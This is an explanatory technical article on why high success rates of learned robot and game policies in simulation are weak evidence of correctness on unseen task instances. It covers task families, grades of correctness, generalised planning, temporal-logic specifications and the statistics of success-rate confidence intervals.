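# Why a high success rate in simulation is weak evidence that a learned policy is correct on unseen tasks

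## Policies, task instances and success rates

In robotics and game-playing research, a policy is a rule that picks an agent's next action from its current observations. Most policies today are neural networks trained on data, and researchers usually judge them by running them many times in a simulator and counting the successes. In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) ran π0.5, a well-known robot policy, on ten pick-and-place tasks from LIBERO, a standard simulated benchmark, and it succeeded in all 200 attempts. When they moved the target object 28 cm along the table, it succeeded in about one attempt in ten.

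Both results are accurate counts. They differ because they cover different situations, and to say exactly how takes a small vocabulary.

### What happens in one run

An agent is usually described as acting in a loop. At each time step the world is in some *state*, such as the angles of a robot arm's joints and the positions of the objects on the table, or the pixels on a video game screen. The agent takes an *action*, such as a small movement of the gripper or a press of the jump button, and the world moves to a new state. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, writes a policy as $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. Some policies put all the probability on a single action, so the same state always produces the same move. Others involve chance, such as Singh and Kanjilal's policy, which starts from fresh random noise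 every time it plans.

In practice, an agent rarely has access to the full state. A robot's policy has to work from camera images and joint readings. Vision-language-action (VLA) policies, such as π0.5, take camera images and a written instruction ("put the bowl on the plate") and output movements.

A *simulator* is a program that stands in for the world by computing the next state from the current state and an action. It uses a physics engine for a robot or the rules of the game for a maze. LIBERO's scenes run in a simulator called Robosuite, and in the setup that *GIFT* (2026) describes, the policy receives images and joint readings 20 times a second. Simulators are useful because they can return every object to its exact starting position and run overnight without damaging real equipment.

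A *rollout* is one run of the policy, from the starting state to success, failure or a time limit. Many papers call it an episode or a trajectory. It can be written as the list of states and actions, $(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T, a_T)$.

In a simulator, a short piece of code called the *success check* then determines whether the run counts as a success. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the benchmark, defines the check as a function $g$ that takes a state and returns 0 or 1. The function is built from simple conditions such as Open(X), On(A, B) and In(A, B). For "put the bowl on the plate", the check is roughly On(bowl, plate). The simulation stops once every condition holds.

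A success rate depends on the details of the success check. The evaluator in *OpenRUA* (2026) tests the condition at every simulation step and keeps a success once it has recorded one, so a bowl that reaches the plate and then slides off still counts. An agent's own announcement that it has finished does not count as a success. Some checks are also easy to pass by luck. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) reports that an untrained network passed 8.7% of its runs on 50 two-armed tasks. Nearly all of those passes came from nine tasks, including pressing a stapler and ringing a bell, whose conditions a single contact or a short motion can trigger. A check like On(bowl, plate) also doesn't test how the bowl got there, so two policies that put it on the plate for entirely different reasons both score 1.

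### Rollouts, instances and families

People who report success rates often conflate three things they could be counting. These are easiest to distinguish in a maze.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduces RandomMazes, an environment in which a program generates square mazes between 3 and 25 cells on a side. The agent sees only the 9-by-9 patch of cells around it and has 500 steps to find the goal. Each maze is a *task instance*, meaning one concrete problem with its own layout, objects, starting state and goal. Running a policy 1,000 times in the same maze therefore produces 1,000 rollouts of one task instance.

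If neither the policy nor the simulator involves chance, all 1,000 runs are identical and the last 999 add no information. If the policy acts partly at random, the repeats measure how reliably it gets through this maze, which is useful but doesn't show whether it can solve others. A fixed list of turns would do just as well on this maze.

The *task family* is the set of all instances, possibly infinite, that the policy ought to solve. Here it is every maze the generator can produce. Cobbe and colleagues' generator uses Kruskal's algorithm, which can connect a grid of rooms so that exactly one route joins any two of them. There are 192 ways to do that with a 3-by-3 grid and 557,568,000 with a 5-by-5 grid, not counting the different positions for the start and the goal.

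*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) generalises this by giving each instance a *context* that distinguishes it from the rest of the family: a level number, a list of settings, or most often a seed, which is a number that the generator turns into a level. The context can change only between rollouts. The number of instances an evaluation covered can therefore be found by counting the different contexts it used, rather than the number of simulator runs.

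The meaning of "task" varies in robot benchmarks. In LIBERO, a task is a goal together with a range of starting states, which makes it a small family in its own right. The usual evaluation runs each task 50 times, and in Singh and Kanjilal's main evaluation each run begins from a different starting state. By the definition above, that is 50 instances, though they may be very similar. Other evaluations repeat instances on purpose. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026), which tests how a mirror in the scene affects robot policies, used eight tasks, with five layouts per task and three seeds per layout for the policy's random choices. Each version of the scene therefore had 120 rollouts of 40 instances. The repeats help separate the effect of those random choices from the layout's difficulty, but reading "120 trials" as 120 different problems overcounts by a factor of three.

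Someone also has to decide which tasks belong to a family. The instruction "put the bowl on the plate" doesn't specify which bowls, tables and starting positions to include. Some starting positions clearly don't belong. In a set of LIBERO test files that shifted the target object by 35 cm along one axis, Singh and Kanjilal found that the object started beyond the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks, so no policy could have picked it up. Liu and colleagues' generator can in principle produce infinitely many tasks. They fixed 130 of them for the benchmark, which was a practical choice about what to measure and doesn't settle how much a household robot, say, ought to be able to do.

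### How a policy learns

The rule inside a modern policy comes from a training procedure rather than being written by hand. The procedure adjusts the network's parameters, often millions or billions of numbers, until the policy's behaviour scores well on some measure. There are two main ways to supply that measure.

In *reinforcement learning* the measure is reward. The policy acts, at first more or less at random, the environment returns a number after each action, and the training algorithm changes the parameters so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. What it tries to maximise is usually the discounted return,

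$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. CoinRun, a platform game that Cobbe and colleagues designed for their experiments, has one reward in it, for touching the coin at the far right of the level. They set $\gamma$ to 0.999, so a coin after 50 steps is worth about 95% of its face value and a coin after 500 steps about 61%. An agent that dawdles therefore scores lower, and so does one that runs into an obstacle, which ends the level with no coin at all.

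*Imitation learning* replaces reward with examples. A person steers the robot by remote control, software records each state along with the action the person took, and the network learns to produce the same actions in the same states. The simplest version is behaviour cloning. Given $M$ recorded pairs $(s_j, a_j)$, it looks for parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell\big(a_j, f(s_j, \theta)\big),$$

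where $f(s_j,\theta)$ is the policy's output in state $s_j$ and $\ell$ measures how far that is from what the person did. Santana is explicit that this average is a substitute. The quantity one would like to minimise is the expected error over the expert's full distribution of states and actions, but nobody knows that distribution, so the recorded pairs have to stand in for it.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that a low imitation error does not guarantee that the policy will complete the task when it runs on its own. Completing the task depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the policy gets into. A network can match the recorded actions almost perfectly without having been trained on states where the gripper is two centimetres off course.

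Both methods work from a finite set of instances. For imitation, the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the training data as $N$ demonstrations, each with the context in which the expert performed it, so the data can cover at most $N$ contexts. The number of meaningfully different contexts is often far smaller. For example, LIBERO supplies 50 human demonstrations per task, and according to Singh and Kanjilal all 50 have almost the same layout.

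In reinforcement learning, it is easier to miss that training covers only part of a task family, because a generator can keep producing new levels for as long as training lasts. Cobbe and colleagues trained most of their CoinRun agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, but gave one agent an effectively unlimited supply, drawing each level's seed at random from $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) possible seeds. By the end of training, that agent had played roughly 2 million different levels, or about one in every 2,000 possible levels. Its behavior on the rest depends on how the rule it learned happens to extend to them.

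### Training instances and test instances

A policy learns from *training instances*, and an evaluator then runs it on *test instances*. Most of machine learning routinely keeps the two separate. But Kirk and colleagues note that in much reinforcement learning research, including work on popular benchmarks such as the Atari video games, researchers trained and scored a policy in exactly the same environment.

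Newer game benchmarks tend to separate training and test instances. In Procgen, a collection of games with generated levels, the standard protocol is to train on 200 levels and test on the full range the generator can produce. Some recent robot work does something similar. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) reports one success rate for the training tasks and another for tasks the policy never practised (25 in LIBERO).

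Test tasks are not necessarily new to the policy, though. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared LIBERO's usual test tasks with its training tasks and found that each test task had the same instruction, scene, objects and goal as its training counterpart. Only the starting positions of the objects differed, by amounts too small to notice by eye. A score on tests like these mostly measures how well the policy does on problems it has already practised.

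### The number and the claim

The success rate itself is simple. Run $n$ rollouts, write $y_i = 1$ if rollout $i$ passes the success check and $y_i = 0$ if it doesn't, and take the average:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i .$$

Beside it stands the claim that people would like the number to support. If $X$ is the task family, the claim is

$$\text{for every instance } x \in X, \text{ the policy succeeds on } x .$$

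The formula averages over a sample of instances, but the claim is about every instance. In an average, successes in one place can offset failures in another. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* sensibly gives its eight tasks equal weight, but a policy that always solves seven tasks and never solves the eighth then scores 87.5%, the same as a policy that solves each task in seven of every eight attempts. The difference matters to anyone who needs the eighth task done, because only the second policy ever solves it.

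Suppose the policy and the simulator always behave the same way in the same maze. Then a single failure disproves the claim that the policy solves every maze, so a success rate of 99% means the claim is false. Even a perfect score doesn't show that the claim is true, because most mazes are untested. If a policy solves 1,000 different mazes on a 5-by-5 grid of rooms, there are still 557,567,000 that nobody has run.

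The success rate is still useful. If the 1,000 mazes were drawn at random from the same generator as the rest, solving all of them is real evidence about the others, just as a good opinion poll is evidence about people who weren't polled. But a robot benchmark with 50 near-copies of one table layout is far from a random sample of what the robot might face, and even a good random sample can miss a rare kind of maze entirely. We therefore need to know how much we can infer about untested instances from a high or even perfect success rate, and what other evidence would let us infer more.

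## What it means for a policy to be correct on every instance

In a maze where nothing happens by chance, "the policy succeeds on every instance" means that it gets out of every maze in the family. When the policy or the simulator involves chance, the same policy can pass one rollout and fail another on the same instance. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a rollout on instance $x$ passes the success check. "The policy works" could then mean any of four claims about $p$, some much stronger than others.

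### Four grades of correctness

The weakest claim is that the policy succeeds often on average. If instances come from a distribution $D$, such as the output of a level generator, this means

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[\,p(x)\,] \ge 1-\varepsilon .$$

Such an average can hide an instance that the policy never solves, like the eighth task in the earlier example of a policy that scored 87.5%.

A stronger claim is that $p(x) \ge \delta$ for every instance $x$ in the task family. *Inductive Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Specifications* (Subramanian, Roy and colleagues, 2024) uses $\delta = 0.9$ and estimates each instance's probability from 1,000 rollouts. When outcomes are random, a policy is usually called correct if it meets this condition for a stated $\delta$. Meeting it with $\delta = 0.9$ also guarantees an average of at least 0.9, but does not guarantee a higher one.

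A policy can have a high success rate without being certain to succeed on any instance. For example, if a robot arm gets one attempt at grasping a mug and misses one time in 20, whatever the layout, then its probability of success $p(x)$ is 0.95 on every instance $x$.

Suppose the arm can retry after each miss, without limit. The chance that it has still failed after $k$ independent attempts is $0.05^k$, which shrinks towards zero, so it succeeds with probability 1. The simulator still allows an endless run of misses. The strongest claim is that every trajectory the policy and the world could produce reaches the goal, which rules out such a run. The usual terms are *almost-sure* for success with probability 1 and *sure* for success on every possible path, and *The Complexity of Synchronizing Markov Decision Processes* (2016) uses them too.

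Planning researchers draw a version of this distinction without using probabilities. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2021) defines a policy as a *strong* solution if all its complete runs reach a goal, and as a *strong-cyclic* solution if it can still reach a goal from every state it gets into. *Qualitative Numerical Planning* (Bonet and Geffner, 2019) compares strong solutions to winning strategies against an adversary, and strong-cyclic solutions to winning strategies against nature.

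When there are finitely many states, a strong-cyclic policy succeeds with probability 1. If it has at least probability $q$ of reaching the goal within the next $N$ steps from every state it visits, the chance that it hasn't arrived after $mN$ steps is at most $(1-q)^m$, which goes to zero as $m$ grows. The argument requires only that $q$ be positive, so one can establish success with probability 1 by knowing which outcomes are possible, without knowing how likely they are. This assumes, as *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (2019) makes explicit, that some distribution, possibly unknown, gives each listed outcome a non-zero chance every time.

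Almost-sure and sure success are the same when a rollout has to end within a fixed number of steps and each step has finitely many outcomes. Any failing run then has positive probability, so a success probability of exactly 1 means that no failing run exists. The retrying arm, limited to ten attempts, fails with a probability of about one in ten trillion. This difference from certain success is too small to notice in a simulator or to matter for mugs, but it matters more when the same kind of policy meets a harder instance, as the blocks example below shows.

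### Closed, safe and acyclic

Generalised planning is the branch of AI that looks for one policy to solve a whole collection of planning problems. It has an exact definition of guaranteed success, made up of properties that can be checked separately. In *Learning General Policies From Examples*, Bonet and Geffner (2025) consider deterministic actions and treat a policy as a set of permitted moves, with possibly several in one state. A policy *solves* an instance if every way of following it ends in a goal state after finitely many moves.

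Their account needs two kinds of state besides goals. A *dead end* is a state the agent can get into but from which no sequence of actions leads to a goal. An *alive* state is any other reachable state that isn't a goal: the task is unfinished and still possible. A policy is then

- *closed* if it permits at least one move in every alive state it reaches,
- *safe* if it never reaches a dead end,
- *acyclic* if it has no infinite run.

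The theorem is that a policy solves an instance if and only if it is closed, safe and acyclic on that instance, and that it solves a collection of instances, finite or infinite, if and only if this holds on all of them. If a policy has all three properties, every run ends because the policy is acyclic. The last state can't be a dead end, because the policy is safe, and it can't be alive, because a closed policy would have another move, so it must be a goal. Conversely, a policy that lacks any of the properties has a run that stops in an alive state, reaches a dead end or never ends.

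Closedness is easy to lose by accident. *Learning General Policies from Small Examples Without Supervision* (Francès, Bonet and Geffner, 2021) gives the example of a truck that must fetch a package on a grid and take it to a target cell. One natural rule is "if you don't have the package and are away from it, get closer to it". In the paper's rule language, any quantity that a rule doesn't mention must stay the same, and this policy's quantities include the truck's distance from the target. If the truck moves one cell up, down, left or right, that distance always changes by one, so the rule permits no moves and the truck stays still. To fix this, the rule must also allow the distance to the target to change in any way.

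Safety matters wherever the agent can do something irreversible. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing stones around a warehouse, the player can't pull, so a stone in a corner stays there. A policy that pushes a stone into the wrong corner may still have legal moves, but it can no longer solve the puzzle.

A policy can also have a legal move in every state and keep the goal reachable, yet never reach it. This is the hardest of the three failures to detect from a single state, because each move may look sensible.

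### Clearing block A

Bonet and Geffner's example of a correct policy comes from Blocksworld, a toy domain long used in planning research. Blocks stand in towers on a table, and a gripper lifts one block at a time, always from the top of a tower. The goal is to clear a particular block, A, so that nothing stands on it. There are infinitely many instances, which differ in the number and arrangement of blocks.

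The policy looks at two features of the state. $H$ is true when the gripper holds a block, and $n$ is the number of blocks above A. It has two rules:

$$\{\neg H,\; n>0\} \mapsto \{H,\; n\!\downarrow\}$$

$$\{H\} \mapsto \{\neg H\}$$

The left side of each rule is a condition, and the right side is the change that a move has to make. Under the first rule, if the gripper is empty and there are blocks above A, it picks one of them up. Under the second, if the gripper holds a block, it puts the block down. Because $n$ doesn't appear on the right of the second rule, it has to stay the same, so the gripper may put the block on the table or on another tower but not back above A.

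The policy is closed because the top block of A's tower is always free to lift and the table always has room for another block. It is safe because the gripper can reverse any move, so Blocksworld has no dead ends. It is acyclic because each pick-up lowers $n$ by one and no put-down raises it. If $k$ blocks stand above A at the start and the gripper is empty, A is clear after $k$ pick-ups with $k-1$ put-downs between them, which makes $2k-1$ moves. That is 5 moves for 3 blocks and 39 for 20, and the same argument holds for any $k$.

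The argument also doesn't depend much on what $n$ and $H$ mean. Because $n$ is a whole number that never rises or goes below zero, it can change only finitely many times. $H$ can switch between true and false, but the only rule that makes it true also lowers $n$. Once $n$ has stopped changing, that rule can't apply again, so $H$ can change at most once more. Bonet and Geffner call such a policy *structurally terminating*, meaning that the form of its rules prevents infinite runs on any instance.

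A policy can still be guaranteed to finish when a counter sometimes rises. In their earlier paper, Bonet and Geffner give an example with two counters, $X$ and $Y$, which one could picture as the number of sealed crates and the number of loose items on a bench. Opening a crate lowers $X$ by one and puts some items on the bench, raising $Y$. The policy clears the bench one item at a time before it opens the next crate. $Y$ rises repeatedly, but only when $X$ falls, and $X$ never rises, so the work ends. Nobody can say in advance how long it will take, since a crate may hold any finite number of items. A policy can therefore be correct in this sense and still miss a fixed deadline.

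### The same policy with one constraint removed

Bonet and Geffner then change the second rule to

$$\{H\} \mapsto \{\neg H,\; n?\}$$

where "$n?$" means that $n$ may change in any way. The gripper may now put the block anywhere, including back on the tower it came from. The policy is still closed and still safe, but it is no longer acyclic, because it permits the gripper to lift the same block and replace it forever. It therefore doesn't solve the family. (It does solve the instances with a single block above A, where the first pick-up already reaches the goal.) In the truck example, adding a question mark repaired the policy. Here it breaks it, because $n$ was the quantity that guaranteed progress.

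How would this policy look in a simulator? That depends on how it chooses among the permitted places, which the rules leave open. As an invented illustration, suppose that each put-down lands back above A with probability 0.2, independently of the others, and that a rollout allows 24 pick-ups. A put-down elsewhere is good: the tower ends up one block shorter than before the last pick-up. A put-down above A cancels the pick-up. With $k$ blocks above A, the policy needs $k-1$ good put-downs, after which the next pick-up clears A. There are at most 23 put-downs between 24 pick-ups, so

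$$p(k) = \Pr\big[\mathrm{Binomial}(23,\,0.8) \ge k-1\big].$$

| Blocks above A | Broken policy | Correct policy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | practically 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 99.9997% | 100% |
| 15 | 99.1% | 100% |
| 20 | 50% | 100% |
| 24 | 0.6% | 100% |
| 25 | 0% | 0% |

With 3 blocks, the broken policy fails about once in 130 trillion rollouts. With 20 blocks, it needs 19 good put-downs out of at most 23, and it succeeds about half the time. An evaluator whose instances had up to ten blocks above A would almost certainly record a perfect score for both policies. In the last row, the correct policy fails too, because the rollout's limit is part of the success check and 24 pick-ups can't remove 25 blocks.

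The broken policy meets some grades of correctness and fails others. Its average success rate is near-perfect if tall towers are rare. It meets a floor of 0.9 on towers with up to 17 blocks above A, but falls below it at 18 or more. With no limit on pick-ups, it would succeed with probability 1 on every instance, because it would eventually make enough good put-downs. Success is not guaranteed on any instance with two or more blocks above A.

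The policy's correctness also depends heavily on the 0.2. A neural network that put most blocks on the table but always returned red ones to the tower would be described by the same two rules, yet it would loop forever on any instance with a red block in the wrong place.

Bonet and Geffner's learning algorithm can produce policies that meet the conditions on some instances and fail them on others. It takes example plans from a planner and looks for simple features and rules that generalise them. For the task of clearing a block, one seven-move plan was enough to yield a policy with two features and two rules, which solved all 30 of the larger test instances. The form of the policies guarantees that they terminate, but the algorithm checks that they are closed and safe only by running them on the training instances. In a domain called Childsnack, the learned policy solved all ten training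 instances but only 41.7% of 120 larger ones, even with a short search to help it where no single move fitted its rules. Since its rules can't produce an endless run, the failures must come from missing moves or dead ends.

### Goals that concern the whole run

So far the task has been to reach a state, and the success check has tested one state at a time. Many requirements instead concern the order or duration of events: put the bowl in the drawer and then close the drawer, never touch the hot plate, keep the mug on the plate once it is there. *Temporal logic* is a family of formal languages for such requirements. The basic operators of linear temporal logic (LTL) include "eventually", written $\Diamond$, and "always", written $\Box$. The formula $\Diamond\,\text{goal}$ holds for a run that reaches the goal at some point, and $\Box\,\text{safe}$ holds for a run that never leaves the safe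 states. When a formula replaces the success check, $p(x)$ becomes the probability that a run satisfies the formula, and all four grades still apply.

*Signal temporal logic* (STL) does this for continuous quantities and adds a margin. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) gives the example of a 12 newton-metre limit on the command to a robot's wrist motor. If the command at time $t$ is $u(t)$, the margin is $12-|u(t)|$, which is positive when the robot obeys the limit. The margin for obeying the limit throughout the last second is the smallest margin in that second, and the margin for obeying it at some moment in that second is the largest.

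Mensah and Kress-Gazit used such formulas to re-examine rollouts that LIBERO's own checks had passed. In one task, which is to put two mugs on two plates, a VLA policy called OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 47 times. They reran these successes and let the policy continue for one second after each one. The mugs stayed in place for the full second in only 16 of the 47. In one run, the gripper had never let go of the mug and lifted it off the plate again. Another task is to turn on a stove and put a pot on it. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 49 of 50 runs and π0.5 in all 50. The contact force on the robot exceeded 140 newtons in 42 of OpenVLA-OFT's successes and 47 of π0.5's. That limit comes from a technical specification for robots working near people.

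That second result depends heavily on the formula. Most of the violations were brief, and when Mensah and Kress-Gazit allowed forces of up to 280 newtons as long as they fell below 140 within half a second, the counts dropped to 15 and 12. A check can also be too strict. All five of π0.5's recorded failures on the mug task had both mugs resting on their plates but missed one of the benchmark's position thresholds by less than 4 mm. A policy is correct only relative to a specification, and the one in the benchmark's code may not be the one its users have in mind. The difference can be large. When *STeP* (2026) added explicit constraints to LIBERO tasks, a small VLA policy called SmolVLA completed the task while obeying them in 14% of runs. A controller that tracked the constraints as temporal-logic formulas did so in 80%.

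Without a deadline, no finite run can refute the temporal logic formula "eventually reaches the goal", because the goal might come at the next step. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that this limits learning. Without prior knowledge of the environment, a learning algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy with high confidence after finitely many interactions only if, for some fixed number of steps, the first steps of every run up to that number determine whether it satisfies the formula. The difficulty comes from rare events, since an action that opens a door once in a million tries looks, for the first hundred thousand, just like one that never opens it.

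*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) recovers part of the guarantee. Its algorithm works in stages, each time halving the value it assumes for the smallest transition probability and collecting enough data for that assumption. With probability 1, it outputs only optimal policies after some stage. But that stage depends on facts about the environment that the learner doesn't know, so no one can use the guarantee to confirm that the current policy is already optimal.

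Even a policy perfectly trained to maximise discounted reward may not be the one most likely to reach the goal. Suppose a CoinRun level, with the same discount factor of 0.999, has two routes. A risky one reaches the coin in 50 steps with probability 0.9, for an expected discounted reward of about 0.86. A slow one always reaches it, in 500 steps, for about 0.61. The risky route maximises discounted reward, and a discount factor closer to 1 would only shift the problem to longer levels. As Palasamudram and colleagues note, earlier work had shown that no general translation from reachability into discounted reward preserves even near-optimal policies.

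### Inductive task families

The Blocksworld policy works on every instance because its actions depend only on whether anything is left on A, not on the height of the tower. In other families the right behaviour changes from one instance to the next, but in a regular way. Subramanian and colleagues describe a two-jointed arm that moves blocks from the top of one tower to the top of another. Each move makes the source tower one block lower and the target tower one block higher, so the arm needs different joint angles each time to do the same job.

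They call this an *inductive task* and define it by a base task and two update functions. The base task consists of a specification and a distribution over starting states. One update function changes the basic conditions in the specification (here, the positions of the blocks to pick and the places to put them), and the other changes the starting states. Applying both to instance $i$ gives instance $i+1$. The specification keeps the same form in every instance. The specification is written in SPECTRL, a language that builds tasks from "achieve this", "while ensuring that", "then" and "or".

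If the tasks change in step, perhaps the policies do too. The hypothesis is that there is a function $\Omega$ that turns the right policy for one instance into the right policy for the next:

$$\pi_{i+1} = \Omega(\pi_i), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi_i = \Omega^i(\pi_0).$$

Here each $\pi_i$ is a neural network, and $\Omega$ is a polynomial that acts on its weights one by one. The base policy and $\Omega$ together form a single policy that takes the instance's number as input. This policy is correct if $\pi_i$ meets the chosen grade for every $i$.

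Subramanian and colleagues add that regular tasks don't always have regular solutions. In their second example, an agent has to visit one of two waypoints on its way to a goal while avoiding obstacles, and each instance starts a little further to the right than the one before. The route has to go through the left waypoint for instances 0 to 4 and the right one for instances 5 to 9. Although the tasks change smoothly, the policy has to change abruptly between instances 4 and 5, and someone who had seen only the first five instances would have no reason to expect this. To handle it, they split the task into legs, learn a separate $\Omega$ for each leg, and learn a switch that picks the route from the instance's number.

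The name suggests mathematical induction, which would require proving that the base policy solves the base task and that whenever $\pi_i$ solves instance $i$, $\Omega(\pi_i)$ solves instance $i+1$. Fitting $\Omega$ to a handful of training instances establishes nothing like the second step. Small errors can also accumulate. If each application of $\Omega$ added 1 mm of error to the arm's reach, the error would be 5 mm after five blocks and 3 cm after thirty. In experiments, policies generated this way have solved some but not all instances outside the training set. *Decoupled Behavioral Cloning for Scalable Inductive Generalization in RL from Specifications* (Subramanian, Roy and Bansal, 2026), a follow-up, sets a more modest target. The family is finite, training includes its first and last members, and the aim is a high probability of success on many of the instances in between.

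### When full correctness is too much to ask

For some families, no policy can do well on every instance. Suppose a prize is behind the left door in one instance and behind the right door in another, the two instances look identical, and the agent can open only one door. A policy that goes left with probability $p$ succeeds with probability $p$ in the first instance and $1-p$ in the second, so its success probability can't exceed a half in both. More training wouldn't help, because the agent can't tell which instance it is in.

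Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*. They consider a policy that will meet environments drawn from a distribution, and compare it with two standards. The first is the best single policy for the whole distribution, and the second is the best policy for each environment, chosen by someone who knows which environment it is. They prove that in some families of environments whose best actions conflict, every policy falls short of the second standard by at least a fixed amount, however well it learned the distribution. Letting the agent interact with the new environment before anyone judges it can help, and in the example, looking behind one door would be enough.

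Noise in the physical world can also make guaranteed success impossible. If a gripper drops a glass one time in 50 whatever the policy does, and the glass breaks, then any policy that picks up the glass can reach a dead end. No useful policy succeeds with probability 1, and it might be reasonable to require a probability of at least 0.95 instead. If the glass survives and lands within reach, the policy can retry, which reduces the chance of failure to 1 in 2,500 after two attempts and 1 in 125,000 after three.

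Those figures assume that the slips are independent. If the gripper slips because this particular glass is wet, it will probably slip again, and the repeated failure is due to the instance rather than to luck. The argument for almost-sure success then no longer holds, because it requires every outcome to have a non-zero chance at each attempt.

Accepting a minimum success probability below 1 on each instance is very different from accepting a good average. A policy with $p(x)\ge 0.95$ everywhere fails any given user only occasionally, whereas one with an average of 0.95 may always fail one user in twenty. For noisy tasks, a minimum for each instance is usually the sensible requirement, but it can be impossible to meet when the family includes instances of every length. If moving each block carries a 2% risk of an unrecoverable error, the policy completes a tower of 20 blocks with probability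 $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%, and a tower of 35 less than half the time. As the towers grow, this probability approaches zero, so the policy can't meet any fixed minimum above zero for towers of unlimited height. Whoever writes the specification then has to cap the height, lower the minimum for taller towers, or choose a gripper whose errors the robot can correct.

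## What a simulated success rate measures, and how precisely

A success rate estimates the weakest of the four grades of correctness, the average of $p(x)$ over some distribution of instances. The estimate can be wrong because the evaluator ran too few rollouts or too few instances, because the success check misjudges some runs, or because the simulator doesn't behave like the environment where the policy will be used. More rollouts reduce only the sampling error.

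### Counting successes

Suppose a policy succeeds in 20 independent rollouts out of 20. A policy with a true success probability of 90% would do the same about one time in eight, so the perfect score hardly excludes it. A confidence interval gives the range of true probabilities that a result leaves plausible. The exact method for a two-sided 95% interval puts the lower end at the probability for which 20 straight successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

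$$p^{20} = 0.025, \qquad p = 0.832 .$$

The interval therefore runs from 83.2% to 100%. The "95%" means that if many evaluators ran tests like this one, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true value.

After a test with no failures, people usually want to know how high the failure rate could still be. If it is $f$, the chance of $n$ clean rollouts is $(1-f)^n$. Setting that to 5%, and using the fact that $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$, gives

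$$f \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

If a policy succeeds in all $n$ rollouts, we can rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about $3/n$. The exact bound is 14% for 20 rollouts and 5.8% for 50. The 20-rollout bound is a little tighter than the interval above, which splits its 5% between the two ends. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 rollouts without a failure.

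π0.5's 200 successes in 200 LIBERO rollouts, described at the start, would rule out failure rates above 1.5%, but only for the distribution that the test sampled. That distribution didn't include the moved objects, on which the policy usually failed.

When there are some failures, most people write the interval as $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the success rate. Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLab*, give figures of this kind for their simulated benchmark, which has 120 pick-and-place tasks and normally runs each one ten times:

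| Episodes per task | True rate near 50% | True rate near 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about ±30 points | about ±19 points |
| 100 | about ±10 points | about ±6 points |

They recommend at least 100 episodes for any claim about a single task.

The formula breaks down near the ends of the scale. Nine successes in ten would give an upper limit of 109%, and 20 in 20 would give an interval of zero width. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of 113 methods for controlling robot hands, uses the Wilson interval instead:

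$$\frac{1}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\left(\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\,\right), \qquad z = 1.96 .$$

For nine in ten it gives 60% to 98%, which is a fair picture of how little ten rollouts say.

Published tests are often about that small. In Abuelsamen's survey, only 70 of the 113 papers report how many trials they used to calculate a success rate. Among those that give a count per condition for a real robot, the most common count is ten. Even with 20 trials each, a standard test can't distinguish two policies whose success rates differ by 20 points. Simulation makes larger samples practical, and 200 episodes reduce the worst-case margin to about 7 points. All of these intervals also assume that the evaluator fixed the number of rollouts in advance, so an evaluator who continues until the score looks good needs a different method.

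### A thousand rollouts of a hundred instances

The calculations so far treat every rollout as an independent draw, but often it isn't. For example, suppose an evaluation runs ten rollouts on each of 100 instances drawn at random from the task family. If the policy solves 95 of the instances every time and never solves the other five, its success rate is 95%.

If the 1,000 rollouts were independent draws, the 95% margin of error would be $1.96\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05/1000}$, or about ±1.4 points. But the nine repeats of each instance gave exactly the same result as the first run, so the evaluation contains only 100 independent results. The margin is therefore $1.96\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05/100}$, or about ±4.3 points. The evaluator could easily have drawn two or nine instances that the policy can't solve, instead of five, and running each instance ten times would not have corrected for that.

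Now take a second policy that solves every instance with probability 95%. It has the same average, and for this one ±1.4 is right, because each repeat really does bring new information. The general formula covers both cases. With $m$ randomly drawn instances and $k$ rollouts of each, the variance of the success rate is

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\mathrm{Var}[p(x)] + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,p(x)(1-p(x))\,]}{k}\right).$$

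The term $\mathrm{Var}[p(x)]$ measures how much instances differ in difficulty for this policy. The other term measures chance variation between repeats of the same instance, and only that term shrinks as $k$ grows. All of the variance for the all-or-nothing policy is between instances, so extra repeats do not reduce it, while all of the variance for the even policy comes from chance within instances.

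The per-instance results distinguish the two policies at a glance, although the headline rate doesn't:

| Successes out of 10 | All-or-nothing policy | Even policy (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95 instances | 60 instances |
| 9 | 0 | 32 |
| 8 | 0 | 7 |
| 1 to 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 |

Only the even policy meets a floor of 0.9 on every instance.

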